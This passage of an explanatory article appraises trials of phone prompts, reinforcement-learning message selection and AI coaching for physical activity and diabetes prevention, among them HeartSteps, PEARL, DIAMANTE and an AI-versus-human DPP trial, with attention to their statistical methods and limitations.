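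Weighting, which Murray and Hernán also used on the placebo data, removes it. With q set to 0.5, each of the 80 free moments with a prompt counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, moments, for a total of 50. Each of the 20 free moments without a prompt counts as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, moments, also for a total of 50. The busy moments likewise count as 50 with a prompt and 50 without. The weighted averages are 240 steps with a prompt and 200 without, so the difference is the correct 40, as it would be if the app had sent prompts with probability 0.5 at every moment.

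Centring means subtracting q from A, so that a prompt counts as 0.5 and no prompt as −0.5. This protects the estimate from a bad forecast. Suppose the forecast is 150 steps at every moment, which is much too low when she is free. Without centring, the estimated effect would be 90, the difference between the 240 steps she takes after a prompt and the forecast. Centring also takes into account the 200 steps she takes without a prompt, which is 50 above the forecast. The forecast error then cancels out, and the estimated effect is 90 − 50 = 40 steps.

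In practice, software fits the forecast to the data while estimating the effect, so the errors are usually less crude than this. But by the end of a trial, each person may have hundreds of earlier measurements, and no forecast will use them all correctly. Standard methods for repeated measurements, such as multilevel models, can give biased estimates if they adjust for something earlier prompts may have changed, such as recent step counts.

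HeartSteps had the same 60% chance of sending a prompt at every available moment, so with q set to 0.6 all the weights are 1 and centring doesn't change the result. The forecast still reduced noise. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, adding recent steps to the forecast lowered the standard error from 0.074 to 0.067, about the same gain as recruiting 22% more people.

### Thirty-five extra steps

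The table shows the effect of a prompt on steps in the next 30 minutes, when people took 253 steps on average. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if prompts had no effect.

| Compared with no prompt | Average over six weeks | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | +14%, or 35 steps (p = .06) | +66%, or 167 steps (p < .01) |
| Prompt to walk | +24%, or 59 steps (p = .02) | +107%, or 271 steps (p < .01) |
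| Prompt to sit less | No detectable effect | |

The average effect of any prompt is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% fewer steps to 31% more. But there is good evidence that walking prompts changed what people did, at least early on. Prompts to sit less may have worked without the trial detecting it, because some suggested movements that don't add steps, such as stretching the arms.

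The researchers analysed the logarithm of the step count because a few half-hour periods had far more steps than the rest. On that scale, going from 0 steps to 10 counts more than four times as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The average could therefore rise mainly because prompts got people out of their chairs, even if they led to few real walks. The figure of 35 steps appears to have been calculated as 14% of 253, so it may not match the average number of steps added.

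The trial measured the effect of sending a prompt, whether or not anyone saw it, as an intention-to-treat analysis would. If people saw two-thirds of the prompts, as the pilot tests suggested, and the unseen ones had no effect, then each prompt they saw added a little over 50 steps.

Either way, the gain is small. Three prompts a day at 35 steps each would add 105 steps, about 1% of the 10,000 daily steps that Klasnja and colleagues say roughly match the recommended activity level.

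Walking prompts may work better at home or at work, where they raised step counts by about 53%, compared with 5% elsewhere. However, the difference was barely significant (p = .049) and came from one of several exploratory analyses, so an app shouldn't rely on it until another trial confirms it.

These estimates come from 37 people, far too few for most ordinary trials. An MRT needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison across many decision points, up to 210 in HeartSteps. Even so, HeartSteps was somewhat too small for its main question. Based on the standard error that Qian and colleagues report, a trial would need about 76 similar people for an 80% chance of detecting a 14% increase. Sending each person more prompts can't fully replace recruiting more people, because people differ in how they respond and too many prompts may wear them out.

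### How fast the effect faded

On the first day, a prompt raised steps by 66%, with an interval from 22% to 126%. Halfway through the trial, the estimate had dropped to 16%. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to this decline, and a more flexible curve stayed fairly close to the line. The line reaches zero after about 28 days and is negative for the last two weeks. The negative values are weak evidence that late prompts discouraged walking, because a fitted line is least reliable at its ends, but there is also no sign of a lasting benefit.

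People may have got used to the prompts, found them annoying or lost interest in a new app. We can't tell from HeartSteps which of these explanations is right, or whether fewer prompts would have worked for longer, because everyone had the same schedule. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some people to one prompt a day and others to three for the whole trial. The designers of BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, randomized both once per person and repeatedly. They randomly assigned each person at the start to get a step goal either every day or with occasional rest days, and they randomized activity prompts five times a day. They set the chance of a prompt at 30% each time because they expected people to tolerate only about 1.5 a day.

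Some prompts may have the opposite of the intended effect. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) describes a trial in which notifications about activity slightly increased step counts, but notifications about mood made people's mood worse by 0.017 points. The standard estimator was not precise enough to detect this tiny drop, though two newer versions were. A company that sent such messages to millions of people without randomizing them would probably never detect it.

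One possible remedy for fading is to send fewer prompts to people who have stopped responding. Qian and colleagues describe a second HeartSteps trial in which an algorithm lowered the chance of a prompt when its effect seemed to be weakening. This is a use of reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which an algorithm learns from responses which action to take next. Weighting then becomes essential, because the probability of a prompt depends on what the person did before. (PEARL, a later trial with 13,463 Fitbit users, tested RL on a much larger scale.)

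HeartSteps II extended the trial to a year. Its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022), gives the sample as 96 inactive, overweight adults in one passage and 60 in another. A reinforcement learning algorithm randomized walking prompts five times a day. The app could also suggest moving around whenever someone had taken fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes. The trial's registry entry, *Developing Dynamic Theories for Behavior Change* (University of Southern California), lists the study as completed.

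A year of data could show whether prompts still work after the novelty wears off, but only if the analysis includes people who lost interest. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from 10 participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key data were missing. People with such complete records are probably more engaged than the other participants, so their results are a poor guide to the average effect of a prompt.

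### Heart patients with smartwatches

The VALENTINE study tested similar prompts on people in cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for patients with heart disease. For six months, participants had a 25% chance of getting a text message at each of four times a day. The messages matched the time of day, the weather and how long the person had been in the programme. The outcome was the number of steps participants took in the next 60 minutes.

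The researchers analysed Apple Watch and Fitbit users separately because the two devices measure activity differently. The results by period come from HCPLive's *Periodic Text Messages Can Improve Daily Activity During Cardiac Rehab* (2024), and the intervals for the first month from *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (2026):

| Effect of a text on steps | Apple Watch | Fitbit |
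|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | +10% (−1% to 20%) | +17% (7% to 28%) |
| Days 31–120 | +1% (−4% to 5%) | No effect seen |
| Days 121–182 | +6% (0% to 11%) | No effect seen |

The effect faded here too, even though people received about one activity text a day instead of the three planned in HeartSteps. The small recovery among Apple Watch users at the end is hard to interpret because it was barely significant and Fitbit users showed nothing similar.

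The 2026 analysis, which covered 108 people and 70,552 randomizations, looked for features of the texts or the patients that made a difference, but found none that mattered consistently. Men and people under 65 responded more strongly in some comparisons. However, five of the 64 comparisons in the tables were statistically significant, and about three would be by chance alone.

For both devices, texts that used the person's name worked about 1% less well than texts that didn't, and the intervals rule out an advantage of more than about 6%. Adding a name is the most superficial kind of personalization, though. The trial can't show whether matching texts to the weather or the time of day helped, because it compared them with sending no text, not with sending generic ones.

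VALENTINE also included an ordinary randomized trial of the whole programme, which combined the texts with an app for tracking activity and setting goals. In *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*, Golbus, Gupta and colleagues (2023) assigned 220 patients to the programme or a control group and gave everyone a smartwatch. The main outcome was the change in how far patients could walk in six minutes. After six months, Apple Watch users in the programme had gained 31 metres more than the control group and Fitbit users 7 metres less, but neither difference was significant. Daily steps didn't differ clearly either. At three months, Fitbit users in the programme had gained 66 metres more on the walking test than the control group, but the researchers advise caution about that result.

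These findings are consistent with the early effect of the texts. Fitbit users started at about 7,000 steps a day, or roughly 440 per waking hour. A 17% increase for one hour is about 75 steps, and people got about one activity text a day, so the texts would add about 75 steps a day. After three months, the interval for the programme's effect on Fitbit users' daily steps ran from 798 fewer to 1,394 more, so the trial could not have detected a gain that small. The MRT detected a real change in behaviour, but it was so small that it would do little for a patient's fitness even if it lasted.

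### What happens after the first half hour

Qian and colleagues give compensation as one reason a prompt can improve the proximal outcome without improving the distal one. For example, someone who takes a walk after a prompt may skip the one they had planned for the evening. A prompt's effect can also be delayed. BASICS-Mobile, an app to reduce smoking and heavy drinking among students, suggested other activities in the afternoon, but students might not need them until the evening.

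Researchers can look for such effects by measuring a later outcome, such as steps over the rest of the day, but they must decide how to handle the prompts sent in the meantime. Boruvka and colleagues average over whatever prompts the trial's schedule sends next. Lin and Qian compare sending one prompt with sending none, with no further prompts in either case during the measurement period. Their version is easier to interpret but can leave much of the data unused. In HeartSteps, someone who was always available would get no prompt at four decision points in a row only 2.6% of the time.

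Step totals also vary more over longer periods. If a person's daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, researchers would need about 115,000 days in each comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 35-step difference in the daily total. HeartSteps had 1,848 days in all, so it can't rule out that people made up for the extra steps by walking less later. Yu and Qian (2024) address a narrower question in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, modelling how the effect of a HeartSteps prompt changes within the period after it.

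Even a lasting increase in steps would show only that the prompts changed behaviour. Researchers know from other evidence that walking is good for people. Like an N-of-1 trial, an MRT can't test what prevents heart disease, because each person is prompted at some times and not at others throughout the trial.

The design also can't show whether advice is true if researchers measure only whether people comply. To test the message about late coffee, for example, they would have to measure sleep as well as coffee drinking. That would work because any effect on sleep would appear within hours. For advice whose benefits take years to appear, they would need other evidence.

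### Messages that are never the same twice

The VALENTINE study drew on 284 activity texts written in advance, so its researchers could count how often each one was sent. An LLM can write a new message every time, and researchers can't estimate the effect of a message that is sent only once.

Researchers can still estimate the effect of the system that writes the messages. Qian and colleagues point out that "an activity suggestion" in HeartSteps already covers prompts with different wording and content, and they treat it as one "compound treatment". For an LLM, the treatment would be whatever the system writes at that moment, compared with sending no message. The result is an average over all the messages it wrote, good and bad. It applies only to that system, so researchers should keep the model, its instructions and its access to user data the same throughout the trial. If the model changes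 during the trial, they should analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

A useful addition would be to have the LLM write a message at every available decision point and only then randomize whether to send it. Researchers could then sort all the messages, sent and unsent, by content, for example into those that suggest a walk and those that suggest stretching. They could estimate the effect of sending each kind by comparing the times it was sent with the times it was written but not sent. Without the unsent messages, they wouldn't know which times to use for comparison.

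This wouldn't show that walking messages work better than stretching messages, because the LLM might suggest walks mainly on sunny days. To compare the two fairly, the researchers would have to randomize the instruction the LLM receives. Each extra option leaves fewer moments for each comparison, so such trials need more people or more time. Lin and Qian provide a sample-size formula for comparing several message types when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the person opened the app.

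*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomizes the system instead of the message. Each day for about four weeks, participants get an activity message from one of five systems, chosen at random. Some use an LLM, and some use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which kind of message gets the best response in each situation. Because participants get a message every day, the study can show which system does best but not whether any of them is better than sending no message. Each participant also gets only five or six days with each system, in a mixed order, so a system that needs weeks of data about someone might do better if it were the only one they used.

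Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) used the method in a classroom. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, 25 psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the researchers randomized whether the student saw feedback from an LLM and whether the student reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The researchers did not randomize how the LLM worded the feedback.

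Students gave the highest ratings to feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks, scoring it 1.29 points higher on a 7-point scale than reflection on the whole session without feedback. But they used strong questions less in their next session, according to software that scored their skills. The drop may be due to chance, since the researchers tested four skills and several combinations, and students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. If the drop is real, a company that chose its AI feedback by user ratings alone would have picked the version that led students to use strong questions less.

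## PEARL: learning which prompt to send to 13,463 Fitbit users

In HeartSteps, a prompt added a few dozen steps, and the effect faded within weeks. Prompts might work better if an app could learn which message suits which person, and when. In 2024 Google tested this on Fitbit users with reinforcement learning (RL). *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that after two months, people whose prompts were chosen by the algorithm had increased their daily steps by about 200 more than people who got no prompts. It is less certain that they did better than people who got random prompts.

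### One bank of messages, four groups

The PEARL trial enrolled 13,463 American adults aged 22 to 60 through a card in the Fitbit app. All said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and Google didn't pay them. For 60 days, three of the four groups got one prompt a day, at 6 am or 3 pm. The prompts came from a bank of about 155 messages on six themes, such as planning, the benefits of activity and the person's ability to be active. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which came from LLMs.

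Each day, the app could send a message on one of six themes at one of two times, which made 12 options. In the random group, it picked one of the 12 at random. In the survey group, it favoured themes that each person's answers at the start had identified as obstacles, giving each theme a weight of 5 minus the person's score for it. For example, a woman might score 2 for planning and for social opportunity, 3 for physical opportunity and for prioritizing exercise, 4 for ability and 5 for seeing the benefits. Her weights would be 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so she would get a planning message on about 27% of days and never get one about benefits. In the RL group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose among the 12 options.

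The control group got none of these messages but still received Fitbit's ordinary notifications, including automatic reminders to be active. PEARL therefore tested the effect of adding a daily prompt to those notifications.

### How the algorithm chose and learned

Every night at midnight, the software collected the latest data on each person in the RL group, including their steps over the past week, their recent prompts and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It combined these with fixed facts such as age and survey answers. It then used gradient boosting, the same technique as the Weizmann blood sugar model, to predict how the person would respond to each of the 12 options, and chose a prompt by 5 am.

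PEARL tried to maximize a reward, defined as the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after a prompt. If a woman normally takes 5,000 steps on a weekday and takes 5,500 after a prompt, the reward is 0.10. A man who normally takes 2,500 needs only 250 more for the same reward. A prompt can be credited with steps that another prompt caused, because the 24 hours after a 3 pm prompt include the next morning, when another may arrive.

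The app sometimes sent an option other than the one with the highest prediction. The paper's formula for this choice contradicts its explanation, but the explanation implies that the app followed the prediction 70 or 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of the 12 options at random. At 70%, the option with the highest prediction had a 72.5% chance of being sent, and each of the others had a 2.5% chance.

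Once a week, the researchers retrained the model on all the RL group's prompts and responses so far. To judge a new way of choosing prompts, they used importance sampling, the same kind of weighting that corrects for unequal chances in a micro-randomized trial. Suppose one type of user got the favourite prompt, a morning planning message, on 725 out of 1,000 days and an afternoon ability message on 25. To estimate what would happen if those frequencies were swapped, the software counts each ability day as 29 days (0.725/0.025) and each planning day as about 0.03.

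Those 25 days can represent 725 because they were picked by chance, so they should otherwise resemble the days with other prompts. If an option had no chance of being sent, there would be no days to weight. An estimate from 25 days is still noisy, which is one reason to combine data from thousands of users.

Everyone in the RL group got a prompt every day, so the algorithm could learn which of the 12 options worked best but not whether sending nothing would have been better.

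### Learning from logs instead

RL can also learn from existing records of people who were not randomized. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Fitbit data and medical measurements from 205 participants in All of Us, the US research programme that Google also used to test Health Age. The algorithm treats the pattern of steps a person took over 90 days as the action, and the reward reflects blood glucose, body mass index and blood pressure. It then prescribes a pattern of daily steps for the next 90 days. It generally recommends more steps and a steadier routine, adjusted for age, sex and the health measurements. The paper has an interactive web app.

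The general advice is sensible, but the personal adjustments are open to confounding. For example, an arthritis flare-up can make a man walk less while the steroids he takes for it raise his glucose. The method assumes that a person's next measurements depend only on the current ones and the steps taken, but the measurements don't include arthritis or steroid use.

In PEARL, a person's circumstances could affect which prompt they received only through data the software had recorded, and the researchers knew the probability of each option. Because the reward was steps, the algorithm learned which prompts change behaviour. Lin and colleagues wanted to know which behaviour improves health, but nobody had randomized how many steps people took.

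### More steps in every group

All four groups walked more during the trial than in the month before it. In the first month, the control group gained 390 steps a day, perhaps because spring was coming or because people who join an exercise study are already planning to exercise. The RL group gained 676. If Google had measured only the RL group, the prompts would have appeared to add 676 steps a day, but the control group gained more than half that many without them.

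The table compares the groups' gains in daily steps, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. (The paper's regression gives slightly different gaps from subtracting the group averages.)

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | Primary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL vs no prompts | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) | No |
| RL vs random | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) | Yes |
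| RL vs survey | +238 (86 to 391) | +135 (−25 to 295) | Yes |
| Random vs no prompts | +78 (−79 to 234) | +63 (−102 to 228) | Yes |
| Survey vs no prompts | +58 (−97 to 212) | +75 (−87 to 237) | No |
| Survey vs random | −20 (−172 to 132) | +12 (−148 to 172) | Yes |

Random prompts did not clearly work better than no prompts, but they may still have had a small effect. If one prompt a day adds 35 steps, as it did in HeartSteps, the effect would probably be too small to detect even in a trial of this size.

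Choosing messages by survey was no better than choosing them at random. The survey group received the most messages about physical surroundings, which users in all groups rated lowest. Comments suggested that these messages often wrongly assumed, for example, that the person had sidewalks or stairs nearby. A survey may correctly identify what keeps someone from walking without showing which message would help. According to Tundra Space's *Testing Responses of Young Adults to Intervention Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, a University of Michigan trial is also comparing messages chosen by a rule with random messages and no messages.

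The RL group's lead over the controls was smaller in the second month, but this is weak evidence that the lead was fading. In a model of daily steps, the lead shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps each day, with an interval from a decrease of 3.4 to an increase of 2.2.

It is also unclear why the RL prompts worked better. Compared with the random group, the RL group got 10% more messages about ability and 7% more afternoon prompts. Those shifts are too small to explain the result, because even if no prompt changed in both ways, each changed prompt would have had to add almost 900 steps to raise the average by 147. If the lead is real, most of it must come from matching prompts to people or days. The model relied most on people's usual step patterns, weight and age, so it may have mainly learned what suits different types of people. As with ZOE's food scores, giving some users prompts chosen for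 someone else would test this.

Among those who answered the exit survey, 37% of the RL group rated the prompts' customization favourably, compared with 27% of the random group. These opinions are inconclusive because 11% of the control group also rated the customization favourably, although they had never received any prompts.

### None of the primary comparisons was significant

Lee and colleagues chose four comparisons in advance as the trial's main test, all at two months. None of the four was statistically significant. The p values were 0.076 for RL against random prompts and 0.098 for RL against survey prompts, and both became 0.195 after correction for four comparisons. RL against no prompts was not one of the four, although the abstract reports it under the "prespecified primary analyses".

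The comparison with no prompts has an uncorrected p value of 0.01. If it had been a fifth primary comparison, the corrected value would have been about 0.06. The first-month results are stronger, but they were secondary.

However, the analysis may have been too cautious. The standard error for RL against random prompts is 82.8 steps, close to the 82.6 we get by treating each person's steps before and during the trial as if they came from two unrelated people. The same calculation reproduces the other two-month standard errors to within 1%. But people who walked a lot before the trial probably tended to walk a lot during it, and accounting for this would make the comparison more precise. If the correlation between steps before and during the trial was 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 60. Both comparisons would then be just significant, with corrected p values of about 0.04.

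Everyone in the RL group shared one model, so one person's response could change the prompts that others received later. Standard statistical methods assume that participants don't affect one another, so Lee and colleagues warn that their p values may be too small. The trial also tested only one run of the algorithm. With different early responses, the algorithm might have learned to send different prompts.

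The RL prompts therefore probably worked better than the random ones, at least at first, but the trial doesn't establish that they still did after two months. A reanalysis could help, but the data are not public because the company restricts access, according to the study's preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025).

### The 43% who were left out

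The analysis covers 7,711 of the 13,463 people who entered the trial, or 57%, though the paper gives the figure as 68%. Of the rest, 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 had too little data (fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in one of the three months). Most of the other 2,700 or so had apparently averaged 8,000 steps or more before the trial, although they had said otherwise when they signed up.

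Excluding people for what they did after randomization can bias the comparison, because the prompts may have influenced who stayed. Exclusions based on step counts from before randomization don't carry this risk, since group assignment can't have affected those counts. Researchers analysed 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group and 59% of each of the other two. In the control group, 13.5% of people withdrew, compared with about 10.6% in the other groups.

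The bias could make the RL prompts look better or worse than they were. They would look better if eager people left the control group because they received no messages, since the remaining controls would be less motivated. They would look worse if the controls who left were mostly people who had stopped exercising.

The difference in dropout rates is too small to easily explain the RL group's 210-step lead. If RL users had dropped out at the same rate as controls, about 6% of those in the analysis would have been missing. To produce the lead on their own, these extra users would have had to gain about 3,300 more steps a day than the other RL users. But even equal dropout rates wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison, because different kinds of people might leave each group. Lee and colleagues found that the data were not missing purely by chance, and they acknowledge that their analysis is not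 a true intention-to-treat analysis.

A Fitbit also counts steps only while someone wears it, so a prompt could raise the count just by reminding people to put it on. The random group's small gain suggests this effect was not large. The results are less certain for men, since 86% of the people analysed were women.

### What 200 steps may be worth

An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, or 4% of what participants walked before the trial. Lee and colleagues suggest that 200 to 300 more steps a day can contribute to better health if people keep them up and also do some vigorous activity. They cite studies in which people who walked more had less disease.

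By Google's Health Age formula, walking 210 extra steps a day lowers the Health Age of someone who walks little by about seven weeks. If each additional year of Health Age raises the risk of disease by 2 to 10%, a reduction of seven weeks lowers that risk by 0.3 to 1.3%. Among 10,000 people of whom 1,000 would otherwise develop a disease over ten years, that would mean 3 to 13 fewer cases.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that people keep walking the extra steps for a decade, when the trial lasted two months, and that the whole association between steps and disease is causal. *Low daily step count linked to dementia and stroke risks* (Sarwar, 2026) reports on a study in which the least active people were also more likely to have obesity, diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, all of which could confound the association. PEARL did not measure fitness, blood pressure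 or any other health outcome that could narrow the range.

### DIAMANTE: a larger gain in a smaller trial

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial of text messages chosen with RL for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The participants spoke English or Spanish, and some came from public clinics in San Francisco. One group got only a weekly question about mood. The other two also got daily text messages about their step counts and reasons to walk. The app chose these messages at random for one group and with RL for the other.

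The algorithm used Thompson sampling, which explores most when it has little evidence. For each option, it keeps a range of plausible effects, draws one value at random from each range and sends the option with the highest draw. If one of two messages seems to add 200 steps and the other 150, each with a standard error of 100, the algorithm will send the second about 36% of the time. When more data have reduced the standard errors to 20, that falls to about 4%.

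Over the 24 weeks, the RL group gained an estimated 606 steps a day, compared with 136 in the weekly-message group and 59 in the random group. The RL group's advantage over random messages was more than three times as large as in PEARL. The researchers calculated that this advantage was highly significant, but there are several reasons to doubt its size.

The RL group started lower than the random group. In the researchers' model, it went from 3,197 steps a day to 3,803, while the random group went from 3,698 to 3,757, so the RL group finished only 46 steps ahead. The starting difference could easily have arisen by chance, but a group that starts low by chance will often rise without any help.

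The model also allowed people to start at different levels but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. This makes the result look more certain than data from 168 people can justify. If individual changes over the 24 weeks had a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, the margin of error for comparing two groups of about 55 people would be roughly 750 steps, which is larger than the difference itself.

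Both daily groups had "no message" as an option, but the RL algorithm chose it less often than random selection did, so the RL group received about 18% more messages. Part of any benefit could therefore come from the number of messages rather than the choice of message. Phones also counted steps, and messages about yesterday's total may have encouraged people to carry their phones more.

DIAMANTE recruited 195 of a planned 276 participants, partly because of the pandemic. The researchers excluded 27 (14%) after randomization, including people who never installed the app or had fewer than 28 days of step data. This loss was much smaller than PEARL's. DIAMANTE supports the idea that RL messages can help people who are ill and walk little, but PEARL's estimate of the effect is more reliable.

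### Rewarding more than the next day's steps

PEARL's reward covered only 24 hours, so the algorithm was not penalized for sending a prompt that got someone walking that day but made them ignore the app the next month. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller lead in the second month to this and suggest rewarding lasting habits as well.

A trial called ADAPT, planned to start in autumn 2026, takes that approach. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to suggest activity to each of 75 people. Its reward is a weekly measure of how people feel about being active, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to continue. A week's 12 decisions share one reward, so the algorithm also uses earlier signs, such as steps in the four hours after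 each decision, to estimate which suggestions helped.

The algorithm also estimates how useful each person finds the suggestions, based partly on whether they open the app, wear the Fitbit and answer surveys. If someone seems to be tiring of the suggestions, it can factor in the later harm of sending another and send nothing. While suggestions are switched on, sending one and sending nothing each have at least a 10% chance, so researchers can still compare the two. A weakness of the reward is that people could come to feel better about exercise without doing more of it.

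## AI coaches compared with people and simpler apps

PEARL tested how to choose one message a day. A full coaching programme adds lessons, goals, food and weight logs, and sometimes conversation. Researchers can test the whole programme by randomly assigning people to it or to a comparison group, and what they learn depends on what the comparison group gets. Comparing the programme with no programme shows whether it helps at all. Comparing it with a human coach shows whether software can do the coach's job, although the two can also get similar results because neither helps. Comparing it with the same app without the AI shows what the AI adds.

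### Diabetes prevention without a human coach

The Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) is a year-long course for people with prediabetes on eating better, moving more and losing weight. It grew out of a large American trial of the same name. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 16 studies in which similar programmes reduced new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care.

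An AI that delivers this course has to get people to follow advice that randomized trials have already tested, but it doesn't have to work out from anyone's log which habits are healthy. Getting people to follow the advice would be useful in itself, because only 2.4% of eligible American adults take part in the DPP, and only about 35% of those referred join.

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports a study of 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese. The researchers referred half to an app called Sweetch, with a connected bathroom scale, and half to a remote course led by a human coach. The course had 16 weekly sessions, followed by one or two a month. The researchers then left the providers to run both programmes.

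Sweetch records steps, sleep, location and calendar entries automatically, and users can log their meals. If someone's calendar is full, the software identifies lack of opportunity as the obstacle and picks a prompt suited to it. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust later prompts based on whether the person acted on earlier ones.

To count as a success, a participant had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, throughout the year. They also had to meet at least one of three targets by the end: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while being active for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The figures for completion and for the separate targets come from a review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*:

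| | AI programme (183 people) | Human coach (185 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the combined goal | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and was active 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points* | 26.9% | 26.9% |

*Among the 130 people in each group whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start.

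### What the 15-point margin allows

Failing to find a difference between two treatments in an ordinary trial doesn't establish that they are equally good. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance the largest shortfall they will accept, called the margin, and test whether the data rule out anything worse. Mathioudakis and colleagues set the margin at 15 percentage points. The AI group did 0.2 points worse than the human group, and the lower limit of the confidence interval was 8.2 points worse, which is within the margin, so the AI programme met the test for non-inferiority.

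A margin of 15 points is generous. An AI programme could meet it with a success rate of 17%, about half the human group's 32%. The actual result was better than that, since the AI programme's success rate is unlikely to be below about 24%.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether 24%, the lower limit for the AI programme, is better than no programme. If 20% of similar people would have met the goal without a programme, human coaching added about 12 percentage points and the AI programme, at its lower limit, added about 4, nearly a third as much. But if 25% would have met the goal anyway, the AI programme had no benefit at the lower limit.

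Untreated people can improve quite a lot on these measures. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a comparison of Alive-PD, a fully automated programme, with usual care. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 points with usual care, so many people in usual care probably had a drop of 0.2 points or more. This may be partly because people join such trials after a high reading, and the next one tends to be lower. The same could have happened in the DPP trial, where people met the HbA1c target most often.

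Alive-PD is therefore better evidence that automated coaching works better than no coaching. It used algorithms to set weekly goals based on participants' reported habits, and sent the goals by email, website and phone. Participants lost more weight than the usual-care group, and their fasting glucose fell by 7.4 mg/dL, compared with 2.2 mg/dL in the usual-care group.

When people ignore their programme, it becomes harder for an ordinary trial to show a benefit but easier for a non-inferiority trial to succeed, because two groups that ignore their programmes will have similar results. Half of the human group and more than a third of the AI group didn't complete the DPP.

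The AI programme's advantage in uptake may be larger in ordinary practice. Abusamaan and colleagues paused enrolment whenever no human-led course was due to start within 30 days, which probably increased uptake of the human programme. But the AI programme's higher uptake didn't lead more people to meet the goal. Assuming that everyone who met the goal had started their programme, 34% of those who started with the AI met it, compared with 39% of those who started with a human coach. This comparison isn't randomized, and people who will open an app but not join a course may be less motivated. Because the trial compares referrals, it doesn't show which programme would help a patient more if she were willing to do either.

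Johns Hopkins Medicine announced in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) that the app reduced the risk of diabetes about as much as human-led programmes do. This claim goes further than the trial, which measured steps towards a lower risk and had no group that could show how much either programme reduced it. A physician commenting on the paper by Mathioudakis and colleagues asked how either programme would compare with GLP-1 drugs, the newer injections for diabetes and weight loss, and expected the drugs to do better.

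### The scale was more popular than the AI

*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 151 people from the AI group. Half opened the app on 98 days or fewer out of about 330, and use declined over the year. Compared with the third who used the app least, the third who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the combined goal. Lalani and colleagues don't attribute this difference to the app. Heavy users may have been more motivated from the start, and people who see their weight going down have a reason to keep opening an app that displays it.

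At the end of the year, 128 people rated the features. Half agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, and 45 to 47% said the same about weight and activity tracking. Only 29% said so about the push notifications, which deliver most of the AI's personal advice. The notifications may have helped people without their noticing. But the ratings raise the possibility that a connected scale and a step counter would have worked as well without any AI. The trial can't rule that out because no one received only those two devices.

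There is also little sign that people became more active. The 151 participants had a median of 250 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week at the start, already well above the 150-minute target. At 12 months, the median was 210 minutes for the AI group and 174 for the human group. The starting figure covers only part of the AI group, so it doesn't establish that activity fell, but the AI group's higher median at 12 months isn't evidence that its activity rose.

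### A nutrition chatbot with and without an LLM

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested what an LLM adds to a simpler chatbot. The simpler version read people's food diaries from the app MyFitnessPal and reported on calories and nutrients using fixed templates. A second version had an LLM reword the templates. A third also offered counselling, in which users described a problem, such as eating more when stressed, and the LLM replied with comfort and a suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the three versions, and 81 people completed the seven-week study.

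In the trial, rewording the chatbot's messages made no clear difference to how much people used it. Participants with the plain version went from 23 messages in the first week to 10 in the last, and those with the reworded version went from 24 to 10. Before the trial, twenty people had compared reworded messages with the originals. They preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

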